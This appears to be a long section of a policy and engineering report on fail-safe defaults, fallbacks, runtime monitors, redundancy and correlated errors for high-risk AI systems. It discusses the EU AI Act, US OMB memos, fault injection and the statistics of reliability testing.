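If the staff can't decide every application in time, the bank needs a default for the rest, and each possible default harms different people.

| Response to a halt | Who bears most of the harm |
|---|---|
| Hold applications for staff | Applicants with a deadline |
| Refuse by default | Everyone who would have qualified |
| Approve by default | Borrowers who can't repay, and the bank |
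| Apply simple rules | People whose circumstances don't fit the rules |
| Return to the last approved model | People whom the older model treated badly |

Refusing by default protects the bank's money and clears the queue, but if only one in ten of the 1,700 people refused each day asks for a review, staff who are already fully occupied will have 170 reviews a day to do. It also misleads applicants into thinking the bank has considered their case. Telling them that the decision will be late at least lets them try another lender. For asylum, refusal by default is indefensible because it could send someone back to persecution.

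Approving loans by default can harm borrowers as well as lenders, because some borrowers won't be able to repay. The EU's mortgage rules, in a chapter titled *Creditworthiness Assessment*, allow a lender to grant credit only where the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations, and automatic approval skips that assessment. Approval is also hard to undo. The text on Lawplayer bars a lender from later cancelling consumer credit because it assessed the borrower incorrectly, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information.

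In other areas, a provisional yes can be the best default. A benefits agency could pay a modest amount while the applicant waits and promise not to reclaim it from anyone who applied honestly. Without that promise, the applicant could face a Robodebt-style repayment demand a year later. An immigration office could treat an existing permit as valid until someone decides on its renewal. An employer could let every applicant who holds the required licence through to the next stage, which takes up recruiters' time but doesn't give anyone a job by mistake.

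Simple rules can handle any number of applications, and staff can explain them. They suit a salaried applicant with a long credit history, but not a freelancer or someone who arrived in the country last year. The bank should use them to approve clear cases and send the rest to staff. If the rules also reject people, halting the AI system shifts the harm from new parents to freelancers.

The last approved model is the quickest replacement if the new version caused the problem. It would probably work in this example, because the fault came with an update. It wouldn't help if the error were in the income data that both versions use. The bank also needs to remember why it replaced the old version, because if the reason was bias, returning to that version would bring the bias back.

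Most of these choices apply when the whole system has halted, but a model can also receive a single application that it isn't equipped to judge. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US standards institute, calls for evidence that a system "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". For the credit model, this could mean referring an applicant whose kind of income was rare in its training data. The bank's staff can handle 100 extra referrals a day, or 5% of applications. If a recession gives 10% of applicants an unusual income history, the referrals alone create a backlog, even though the model fails safely each time. NIST also asks organisations to consider workable alternatives without AI and to settle who may deactivate a system. The institute is revising the framework.

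### The assessment before first use

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. This includes the bank, a benefits agency and an immigration office, but not an ordinary private employer that sorts CVs.

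The assessment must describe how the organisation will use the system and how often, whom it may affect, and how it may harm them. It must also describe human oversight and what the organisation will do if that harm occurs, including how people can complain. It doesn't have to state how many decisions staff could make without the system. But the organisation must notify the market surveillance authority of the results, and if it reports that the system will make 2,000 decisions a day and that staff will take over if it fails, an official can ask how many decisions the staff could make.

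Article 27 covers the impact that "the use of such system" may have. A bank that reads this literally could leave out the harm from switching the system off. The better reading is that switching it off is one of the planned responses to a risk, so the bank has to explain how it will protect applicants while the system is off.

The 2026 amendments left these elements unchanged. As reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they let organisations refer to or copy relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment. This saves work, but an assessment written to protect personal data may not cover a ten-week queue. The Commission's AI Office must also produce a template. The preprint *Proposing PaFRIA*, written before the high-risk rules were postponed, noted that no template existed yet and proposed involving the people affected. It would be useful to ask them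 about defaults, since an applicant may prefer a late answer to an automatic no, or the reverse.

### The US rule for federal agencies

US federal agencies have a more explicit fail-safe duty. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. It presumes AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for decisions on federal benefits, loans, jobs or immigration. Agencies must ensure that such AI has "an appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm", but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". An agency that has no fail-safe could try to read the second condition as an exemption.

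M-25-21 also requires agencies to have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that performs poorly, and to "safely discontinue" AI that doesn't meet the minimum practices, but it doesn't define "safely". Its requirements apply to the AI functionality rather than the whole information system around it, so an agency can switch off the AI and keep processing claims. The memo is better than Article 27 in one respect, because an agency's impact assessment must cover the effects of "using or not using AI". An agency that follows this properly would have to work out what happens to claimants during a halt.

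An Office of Management and Budget memo requires that people affected by AI-enabled decisions have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. But the office states that the memo creates no rights for the public, so a claimant waiting for review can't rely on it in court.

The 2024 memo did more than M-25-21 to keep human decision-makers in place. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace both the Biden and Trump administrations' memos to a decade of advocacy that led to the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which included the principle of "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback". The 2024 memo applied that principle by requiring agencies to let people opt out of AI in favour of a human decision, where practicable. M-25-21 keeps an opt-out only for pilot programmes, when possible. An agency that had to serve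 people who opted out would have kept some trained staff in regular practice, and those staff would have been available if the AI system was halted.

An agency's chief AI officer may also waive a minimum practice if following it would, on balance, put people's safety or rights at greater risk, or if it would be "an unacceptable impediment" to the agency's critical work. The first ground is sensible, since stopping a system can do more harm than continuing to use it. The second could reward bad planning. If an agency lays off its caseworkers and its benefits model then proves unreliable, the officer can argue that the agency can't function without the model. The officer must put the reasons in writing, recertify the waiver every year and report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days. The agency must generally publish a summary, and readers should check whether it still had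 staff who could have done the work.

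## Detecting failure and keeping the backup independent

An agency that has kept its caseworkers can use them as a backup for its benefits model only if someone notices when the model fails and the caseworkers correctly decide the cases it got wrong. Fail-safe and backup rules in every industry are based on these two assumptions, and both are harder to rely on with AI systems.

### Ways to notice a failure

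A *range check* compares each input with limits set in advance, like the "predetermined boundaries" in recital 75 of the AI Act. It might stop a credit model from scoring an applicant whose stated age is 190. Range checks are simple to run and easy to inspect, but they miss any error that stays within the limits. They would not catch a model that misjudges parental leave, because six months of leave is a valid entry.

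*Out-of-distribution detection* looks for inputs unlike the training data. Developers first measure what is normal, such as the usual brightness of the training images or the usual pattern of activity inside the model. The detector then scores each new input by how far it departs from that norm and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold, as it probably would for images taken through a dusty camera lens.

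*Uncertainty estimates* come from the model itself. An image classifier scores each possible answer, and the system can switch to the fallback if the highest score is low. But models often give wrong answers with high confidence when an input is unfamiliar, as *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) points out. Developers can also train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning, which works only if the models make different mistakes.

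Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a machine-learning model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the planned approach, the second checked for unusual brightness, colour or detail in the image, and the third compared activity inside the model with activity recorded during correct detections. Without monitors, the model made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. With all three, errors on only 10.5% of the images got through, but the monitors needlessly rejected another 31.1%. Dario and colleagues consider this loss of availability too great for safety-critical use.

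Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, studied the factory robot's problem, a detector that misses people. Their detector found 64.3% of the people in a set of photographs. They then added monitors to reject photographs in which it had probably missed someone. With three established out-of-distribution methods, the detector found only about 65% of the people in the accepted photographs, because it can miss people in ordinary photographs too. With a monitor trained on examples of the detector's own misses, it found 84.5%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In bad weather, the same monitor raised the figure only from 66.1% to 71.4%.

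A search for unusual images will overlook cases such as a technician kneeling in a well-lit factory, so the robot's manufacturer would do better to train a monitor on the detector's known misses. Even then, the detector in this test missed about one in six people in the photographs the monitor accepted. The monitor also runs a second large vision model, which could lengthen the robot's safety distance.

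### Benchmark scores

Researchers usually rate out-of-distribution detectors by *AUROC*, the probability that a detector scores a random abnormal input as more unusual than a random normal one. Random guessing scores 50%. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports near-perfect results on many easier image tests, using a large general-purpose vision model. On two harder sets, whose abnormal images resemble the normal ones, it reports 86.5% and 90.8%. An older method, ReAct, scored about 73% and 82% on the same two sets in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026). The ReAct test used more categories of normal images, so the comparison is inexact, but detection seems to be improving.

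A good benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a detector will suit a particular product. Krumpl and colleagues tried 21 detectors on 56 image classifiers with the same architecture but different training, and no detector was best for all of them. Beyond a certain point, training that made the classifiers more accurate made detection slightly worse on average. A manufacturer that improves its model may therefore make its monitor less effective, even if the monitor itself hasn't changed.

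Developers can also tune a detector to the anomalies it is tested on. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports that detectors fitted on some sets of abnormal images improved on those sets, but the gains did not carry over to a set they had never seen. In a factory or a bank, the dangerous anomaly is likely to be one that nobody included in the test set.

### Twenty-one needless halts for each correct one

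AUROC averages a detector's performance over all possible thresholds, but a system in use has to run at one of them. Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 lie outside its limits. Its detector catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm on 2% of the rest. It halts the system correctly 950 times, misses 50 inputs that should have triggered a halt, and halts the system needlessly 19,980 times. Only about one halt in 22 is justified, and staff who keep finding nothing wrong will soon dismiss the alarm.

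Many real detectors do worse than this. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an average "FPR95" of 31.65% for ViM, an established detector, on a standard benchmark of small images. Researchers define FPR95 in two ways. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), it is the share of normal inputs that trigger false alarms when the detector catches 95% of the abnormal ones. At 31.65%, the system in the example would halt needlessly about 316,000 times. In *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), it is the share of abnormal inputs the detector misses when it accepts 95% of the normal ones. The same figure would then mean about 317 misses and 50,000 needless halts. Anyone who finds "FPR95" in a product's technical file should ask which definition the provider used.

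A provider can lower the threshold to catch more abnormal inputs, but this also causes more false alarms. The table shows three possible settings for the example.

| Setting | Correct halts | Misses | Needless halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (catches 99%, 10% false alarms) | 990 | 10 | 99,900 |
| Middle (catches 95%, 2% false alarms) | 950 | 50 | 19,980 |
| Tolerant (catches 80%, 0.2% false alarms) | 800 | 200 | 1,998 |

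Moving from the tolerant to the middle setting prevents 150 misses and adds 17,982 needless halts, or about 120 for each miss prevented. Moving from the middle to the cautious setting prevents another 40 misses but adds about 2,000 needless halts for each one. The right choice depends on how much worse a miss is than a needless halt. If a miss is 50 times worse, the tolerant setting does the least damage overall. If it is 500 times worse, the middle setting is best, and if it is 5,000 times worse, the cautious setting is best.

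The cautious setting therefore suits the factory robot better than a car on a motorway, where a needless stop can itself be fatal.

A needless halt also does more harm when the fallback is already busy. At the bank with 2,000 credit applications a day, staff could handle the 40 or so extra referrals from a 2% false-alarm rate, but a 10% rate would overload them. A provider that aims for 95% detection because researchers usually report that figure has not considered these effects.

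### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can avoid part of the detection problem by monitoring the danger instead of the AI. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the *Simplex architecture* to systems with learned components. In this design, a high-performance learned controller with no safety guarantee normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches control between it and a simple, trusted controller. The monitor only has to check whether the simple controller could still prevent an accident, not whether the learned controller is right.

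A warehouse cart driven at 2 metres per second by a learned controller might have a backup controller that can only brake. If the backup takes 0.1 seconds to react and then slows the cart by 2 metres per second every second, the cart needs 1.2 metres to stop. The monitor must hand control to the backup before the cart's laser scanner measures an obstacle at that distance. With brakes half as strong, the cart would need 2.2 metres, and the monitor would interrupt the learned controller far more often in narrow aisles. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the learned controller's freedom depends on the range of situations from which the backup can provably recover. A backup that can recover from more situations therefore makes the system more useful as well as safer.

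The backup only has to be simple and verified enough to maintain or restore safety, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). It doesn't have to do the learned controller's job. The cart stops delivering parcels when its backup brakes it, so it is fail-safe but not fail-operational. To make it fail-operational, the manufacturer would need a backup that can also follow a painted line to the loading bay.

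Simplex works only if the monitor has its own way of measuring the danger. If the cart's distance readings came from the same camera program that missed a pallet, the monitor would miss it too. Simplex also needs a measurable boundary. No instrument measures how close a credit model is to an unfair refusal, so the bank must rely on range checks, limits on the refusal rate and human review of samples.

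### Two channels, one cause

Safety engineers often use two separate *channels* for one protective job, such as a camera and a scanner that can each stop a robot. If each channel fails once in every 100 times it is needed, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in every 10,000 times (100 × 100).

Now suppose that 10% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a power surge. These shared failures occur on 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of occasions. Each channel's other failures occur on 0.009 of occasions, so they coincide by chance on 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of occasions. Both channels therefore fail together on 0.001081 of occasions, or about once in 925. If a third channel were exposed to the same surge, all three would still fail together about once in 1,000 occasions.

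Engineers call this *common-cause failure*. The main worry of this kind in nuclear control systems is a software fault that exists in every identical copy, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering. The established defence is *design diversity*, which means giving the same job to differently designed systems.

Design diversity can help a system stop safely or keep operating. When two programs disagree, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A railway control system in the Gothenburg area of Sweden therefore turned its signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. To keep operating, a system needs at least three programs and a vote. Neither method detects a mistake that the programs share, so in the railway system such a mistake would leave the signal green.

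### Twenty-seven programs for one job

The Swedish example comes from Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, which tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on 1,000,000 random inputs.

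Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

Some students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. At least two missed one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. One of Knight and Leveson's explanations is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which had been used in an earlier experiment, or a shared teacher, since the common faults appeared at both universities.

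The experiment covered one small task, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of the technique attacked the result, and the two researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that nobody should calculate reliability as if the versions failed independently, not that using several versions is useless. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

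Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. The 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests came from several companies' models and used three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of 1,000,000 inputs, compared with 115 expected. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

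Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three that decided by majority. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of all individual failures. Voting could not correct the circle mistake when two of the three programs shared it, and nearly a third of the groups still failed on some inputs.

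Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems. A vote among five AI-written programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%. This was less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, and the share fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

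### Language models that are wrong together

Language models also share mistakes when they answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company made the same errors more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. A provider that chooses the two best models on the market may therefore get two with unusually similar errors.

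Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with 20 employers, each of which interviewed the quarter of applicants that its language model ranked highest. Even when the employers picked their models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. With unrelated random rankings, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably poor matches whom any recruiter would turn down. But when one model wrongly rejects an applicant, another model won't necessarily correct the error.

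The 60% figure describes which wrong answer two models give, not how often both are wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the second of these with nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one of 1,000 items, but they were all wrong on 51. Kohli converts the average correlation between the models' errors, 0.391, into a number of independent votes:

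9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The nine models were thus equivalent to about two independent ones. Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree, so a "wrong" answer was sometimes only a minority opinion. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) used mathematics problems with definite answers. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 problems. This is about 2.5 times as many as pairwise correlations would predict, so a provider that tests its models only in pairs may underestimate how often they all fail at once.

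The correlation between two systems matters more as each becomes more reliable. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two models are wrong together:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. In one test, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for models from one family. With another method, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from one family. These models made many errors, so their accuracy mattered more than their family.

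For two channels that each fail once in 100 occasions, the same formula gives a joint failure about once in 273 occasions at a correlation of 0.36 and once in 374 at 0.26. Using a model from a different family would then be worthwhile, although joint failures would still be far more frequent than the once in 10,000 expected of independent channels. Correlations between error-prone models may not hold for more reliable ones, so a provider would have to measure the correlation between its own channels.

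### Whether a second model counts as redundancy

Article 15(4) of the AI Act mentions "technical redundancy solutions" but does not define redundancy or require the redundant parts to be independent. Suppose the company with the job-application program built it by adapting a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model that other developers can build on, and then adapted a second copy of the same model as a backup. Under a literal reading of the article, the company has redundancy because it has two ways of doing the same job.

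If the foundation model undervalues foreign nursing qualifications, though, both programs will probably have the same fault. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two instances of one model failed together on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. Using a different model reduced the overlap, but using a different vendor as well made no significant further difference.

Article 15(4) is better read as counting a backup as redundancy only for the failures it is likely to survive. The article presents redundancy as a way to achieve robustness, and a backup that repeats an error does not make the system more resilient to it. This reading also matches the engineering practice of tying each safety claim to a stated kind of fault. A court might prefer the literal reading, but that would help the company little because it would still have to show that the system is "as resilient as possible"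 to errors.

A backup can fail if it shares data with the main system, even if their models are unrelated. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated three AI reviewers who approved actions by majority vote. When all three relied on the same faulty evidence, they approved unsafe actions 97.3% of the time, and switching to different models reduced this only to 96.8%. Separate sources of evidence reduced it to 6.72%. The simulation's design largely determines these figures, but the same problem would occur with the worn-out scanner that garbles CVs. A second model cannot read text that the scanner has destroyed, so the company needs another way to get the CV, such as the applicant's original file.

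A recruiter who reads that file without seeing the program's verdict is much slower than a second model but less likely to repeat the program's mistakes. If the company prefers a second model, it should test both on the same applications and count how often they are wrong together, because their separate accuracy figures don't measure this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends repeating such tests whenever a model is updated, because vendors train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same base models, so two models that used to make different mistakes may make the same ones after an update.

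## What a conformity assessment could verify

A provider that pairs two models has to measure how often both are wrong at the same time. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, the AI Act leaves that measurement to the provider. Outside assessors check biometric systems and AI in regulated products before sale only under certain conditions.

### Who does the checking

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, the assessment procedure depends on what the system is for. Recruitment, credit scoring, benefits, asylum and most other uses listed in Annex III follow *internal control*, in which the provider assesses its own system without a notified body. Annex VI requires the provider to verify that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examine its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system complies, and verify that the design process and the monitoring after sale match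 that documentation.

The Annex VI assessment covers documents and processes. It doesn't require the company with the job-application program to make the program fail on purpose and observe the result. Article 9 of the Act does require tests before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" the provider has defined beforehand, so the documentation should at least contain test results to examine.

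Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can face a stricter procedure. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body. Any other provider must use a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

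While standards are missing, a face-recognition system therefore needs an outside check, but the job-application program does not. Until the robustness standard, prEN 18229-5, is ready, the program's provider has to decide alone whether the program is "as resilient as possible".

The manufacturer of a ventilator or another regulated product follows the assessment procedure in that product's own law and adds the AI Act's requirements to it. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) studied these combinations while the Omnibus was still a proposal. The original Act allowed some assessments that covered the AI system but not the organisation behind it, and they feared that the proposal would allow the reverse. The final text, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, includes assessment of both the system and the organisation. A notified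 body assesses the quality management system, examines the technical documentation, can demand or run further tests, and returns for audits. The text doesn't specify who does this when product law lets the manufacturer assess itself.

AI in a product counts as high-risk under the Act only if product law requires an outside assessment of the product. Jacobs and colleagues point out that most custom-made medical devices don't need one, even in the higher-risk classes. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI, including Article 15, therefore don't apply to the AI in those devices.

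### What the documentation must show

Annex IV of the AI Act lists what the technical documentation must contain. Several items cover how a system fails, though none mentions backup or fail-safe plans by name. The provider must describe the system's limitations, its foreseeable unintended outcomes, the human oversight it needs and its risk management. The provider must also include robustness metrics, and test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. A provider that has not applied harmonised standards must describe what it did to meet the requirements.

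A provider could satisfy this list and still leave an assessor unable to trace a single failure, because the unintended outcomes might be in one chapter, the oversight measures in another and the test logs in an appendix. A better file would have one entry for each foreseeable failure. An entry for a ventilator might state that the pressure sensor can come loose, that the machine detects this within half a second and switches to a fixed setting, and that test 47 demonstrated this response.

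Smaller companies may submit the Annex IV material on a simplified form. The Commission has not yet drawn up this form, but notified bodies will have to accept it. If it has no field for how a system behaves when it fails, assessors will have to request that information separately.

A provider may also lack information about how its system fails. Suppose the company with the job-application program built it by changing another firm's general text-analysis system. Under the amended Article 25, the original firm must tell the company about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it technical access for testing. The original firm has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system should not be changed into a high-risk one. In that case, the company can still test the program from outside, but it must find the failure modes itself.

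### Seven claims about one ventilator

A manufacturer might claim that if its ventilator's control program fails, the machine switches to a fixed setting within two seconds and keeps the patient breathing safely until a nurse takes over. That statement contains at least seven claims for an assessor to check, and they get progressively harder to verify.

The easiest thing to verify is that a fallback exists. The assessor can find the fixed setting in the design, select it by hand and watch the machine run on it. This test takes minutes, but it is worth doing on a machine from the production line because the installed software can differ from what people believe they installed, as it did on Knight Capital's eighth server.

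Next, the fallback has to start when something goes wrong. In *fault injection*, a tester deliberately causes faults, for example by freezing the program, pulling out a sensor cable or feeding in false readings. Suppose a tester injects 400 crashes, 300 freezes, 200 impossible readings and 100 readings that are wrong but plausible. The fallback starts after every crash, freeze and impossible reading, but after only 20 of the plausible ones. It has worked in 92% of the tests, but if half the faults in real hospitals are plausible wrong readings, it will start after only 60% of real faults. The overall percentage mostly reflects which faults the tester chose, so an assessor should ask for the results by type of fault. The tester should also run the ventilator for some days without any faults to count how often it switches to the fallback needlessly.

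Testing the two-second limit takes care because the delay depends on when the program freezes and how long the switch to the fallback takes. Suppose the program sends a signal every second to show that it is running, and a separate timer starts the fallback when 1.5 seconds pass without one. The switch takes 0.4 seconds. If the program freezes just before its next signal is due, the fallback is running 0.9 seconds later. If it freezes just after sending a signal, the delay is 1.9 seconds. A tester who always freezes the program at the same point may never see the longer delay. If a busy processor stretches the switch to 0.6 seconds, the worst case is 2.1 seconds, which exceeds the limit.

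The fixed setting must then be safe for whichever patient is connected. A pressure that suits an adult can injure a newborn's lungs, so the tester needs artificial lungs of several sizes. The test should last as long as a nurse might realistically take to arrive.

For the job-application program, an assessor can do part of this check by counting applications. After a forced halt, the number received must equal the number decided plus the number waiting. If the program received 1,000 applications, decided 640 and has 350 in the queue, ten are missing.

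It is harder to show that the fallback works well enough, because it takes over in unusual circumstances. Suppose the company's simple backup rules agree with experienced recruiters on 90% of all applications, but on only 60% of those that the main program can't handle. If the rules take over only those applications, the lower figure is the one that matters. To measure it, the tester needs cases on which the main program has failed, and a new product may have very few.

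The manufacturer has never met the staff who will have to operate the fallback, but it can test whether nurses are able to do so in a simulated ward, by setting off the alarm and watching what they do. In its guidance on usability tests, the FDA suggests including at least 15 people from each group of users. If all 15 succeed, the true failure rate among such nurses could still be as high as 18%, by the calculation below. The test also can't show whether a particular hospital will have a trained nurse on the ward at 3 a.m., which only the hospital can show with its own drills.

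The last claim is that the whole arrangement fails no more often than some target rate. Testing cannot establish this when the target rate is very low.

Most of these claims concern the complete machine. Nolte and colleagues note that the AI Act's robustness requirement applies to systems, whereas machine-learning research mostly studies models. A model's benchmark score provides almost no information about the rest of the system, such as a cable, a timer or a nurse.

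### Breaking things on purpose

Engineers in functional safety use fault injection mainly to measure *diagnostic coverage*, the share of dangerous faults that a device's self-checks detect. They might force a memory cell to a wrong value, cut a wire or corrupt a message between two processors, and repeat this thousands of times. The method is very good at finding self-checks that don't work. But it measures coverage only of the faults on the engineers' list, and an ordinary hardware list doesn't include problems such as a detector trained on too few pictures of people kneeling.

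Under the single-fault rule in IEC 60601-1, testers of medical devices introduce the failures that the risk analysis identifies as dangerous, one at a time. They might block a fan or disconnect a sensor, and for some failures they may work out the effect on paper instead. Testing faults singly keeps the work manageable, since 20 possible faults require 20 tests, while testing every pair would require 190 and every group of three 1,140.

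AI systems often fail under combinations of disturbances that would not matter alone, such as dim light and a dirty lens. ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (2025), a draft standard for testing neural networks, therefore requires testers to measure each disturbance separately where possible and then in "meaningful combinations". Some limit is necessary because nobody can test every combination, but the word "meaningful" gives testers a lot of discretion.

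In finance, DORA requires tests of the whole organisation. Yearly tests of continuity plans must include cyberattacks and switches from the main systems to the backups. Supervisors also select larger firms for *threat-led penetration testing* at least every three years, in which hired attackers try to break into the live systems that support critical functions. The attackers can try whatever works, so they can find weaknesses that nobody put on a list. But one successful attack doesn't show how often the system would fail by itself.

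An assessment of an AI system could use fault injection to test the fallback's trigger and time limit, single-fault tests to check its end state, and a full rehearsal to test the staff, who can't be tested convincingly any other way. To find plausible but wrong outputs, the provider needs someone to search, as a hired attacker would, for inputs on which the system is wrong and the fallback doesn't activate.

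### No failures in 300 tries

If the ventilator switches correctly after each of 300 injected faults, the manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 100, but not that it will always switch correctly. If the failure rate were 1 in 100, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

After *n* tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so the manufacturer needs 3,000 tests without a failure to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. If one test fails, the manufacturer needs about 474 tests in total, instead of 300, to support a claim of 1 in 100.

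At one injected fault a minute, 300 tests take five hours and 3,000 take just over two days. Providers can therefore easily get a useful reliability figure for many fallbacks. For example, the number of tests required is no excuse for a provider of recruitment software not to know whether its program hands over unreadable CVs at least 99 times in 100.

The tests must be independent of each other and resemble real use. Three hundred photographs of the same technician kneeling in the same spot are closer to one test than to 300. The rule also doesn't cover any kind of fault that the tester left out.

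Systems that run continuously need a limit on dangerous failures per hour. The border between SIL 2 and SIL 3 is one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. To show with the same confidence that a robot's detector fails less often than that, the manufacturer would need 30 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, which would take one robot about 3,400 years.

Butler and Finelli concluded in the early 1990s that nobody can establish the reliability of life-critical software by such tests. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar view in 1993 by a different calculation. They argued that if all you know about a program is that it has run for a certain time without failing, it has roughly an even chance of failing before it has run that long again. A thousand hours without failure, though good evidence about the next thousand, is therefore very weak evidence about the next million.

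Engineers who write *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, reply that they don't have to rely on testing alone. A fixed ventilator setting is simple enough to inspect completely, and a mechanical valve can cap the pressure whatever the software does. Engineers can also divide the claim into parts. If the control program fails less than once in 1,000 hours and the switch fails less than once in 1,000 faults, both will fail together less than once in a million hours. Testing this takes 3,000 hours for the program and 3,000 injected faults for the switch.

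This multiplication works only if the two failures have no common cause, such as an overheated cabinet. Littlewood and Strigini thought that other evidence helps only modestly. Someone who is confident of a million safe hours after testing for a thousand must have been almost as confident before the test. The safety case is still the better approach because it lets an assessor see exactly which beliefs the claim depends on, though it doesn't replace those beliefs with measurements.

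Manufacturers can also collect evidence after sale. A thousand robots running day and night accumulate 30 million hours in about three and a half years. The people who work beside them bear the risk during that time, and the hours are useful as evidence only if somebody notices and reports the failures. The AI Act requires a monitoring plan as part of the technical documentation, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template for it by 2 September 2027. The Commission could usefully use the template to ask providers to log each time a fallback starts, or should have started, since most of these events will be too minor to report as serious incidents.

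### After an update

An updated model is a different program, so its record of failure-free hours starts again at zero. Suppose the manufacturer of those 1,000 robots retrains the detector every month. Together, the robots run each version for about 730,000 hours before the next one replaces it. Even with no failures, this supports a claim of only about one dangerous failure in 240,000 hours, which is in the range for SIL 1. A manufacturer that updates often may therefore be unable to demonstrate that its detector is improving, even if every update improves it.

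Other evidence survives an update better, especially if the fallback is separate from the model.

| Claim | Is the old evidence still good after the main model changes? |
|---|---|
| A fallback exists | Yes, once someone has checked the installed version |
| The fallback starts after a fault | Usually for crashes and freezes, but not for wrong outputs |
| The switch meets its time limit | Only if the hardware and processor load are the same |
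| The end state is safe | Yes, if the fallback uses nothing from the new model |
| The fallback performs well enough | Partly, because the new model may fail on different cases |
| Staff can operate the fallback | Yes, unless screens, alarms or instructions have changed |
| The failure rate is below the target | No |

Changing a system can affect its results even if nobody retrains the model. ISO/IEC note that moving a neural network to different hardware can alter the precision of its arithmetic, and they require any assessment of the move to account for this. For systems that keep learning, they require tests on both new and old data, which would reveal any lost abilities.

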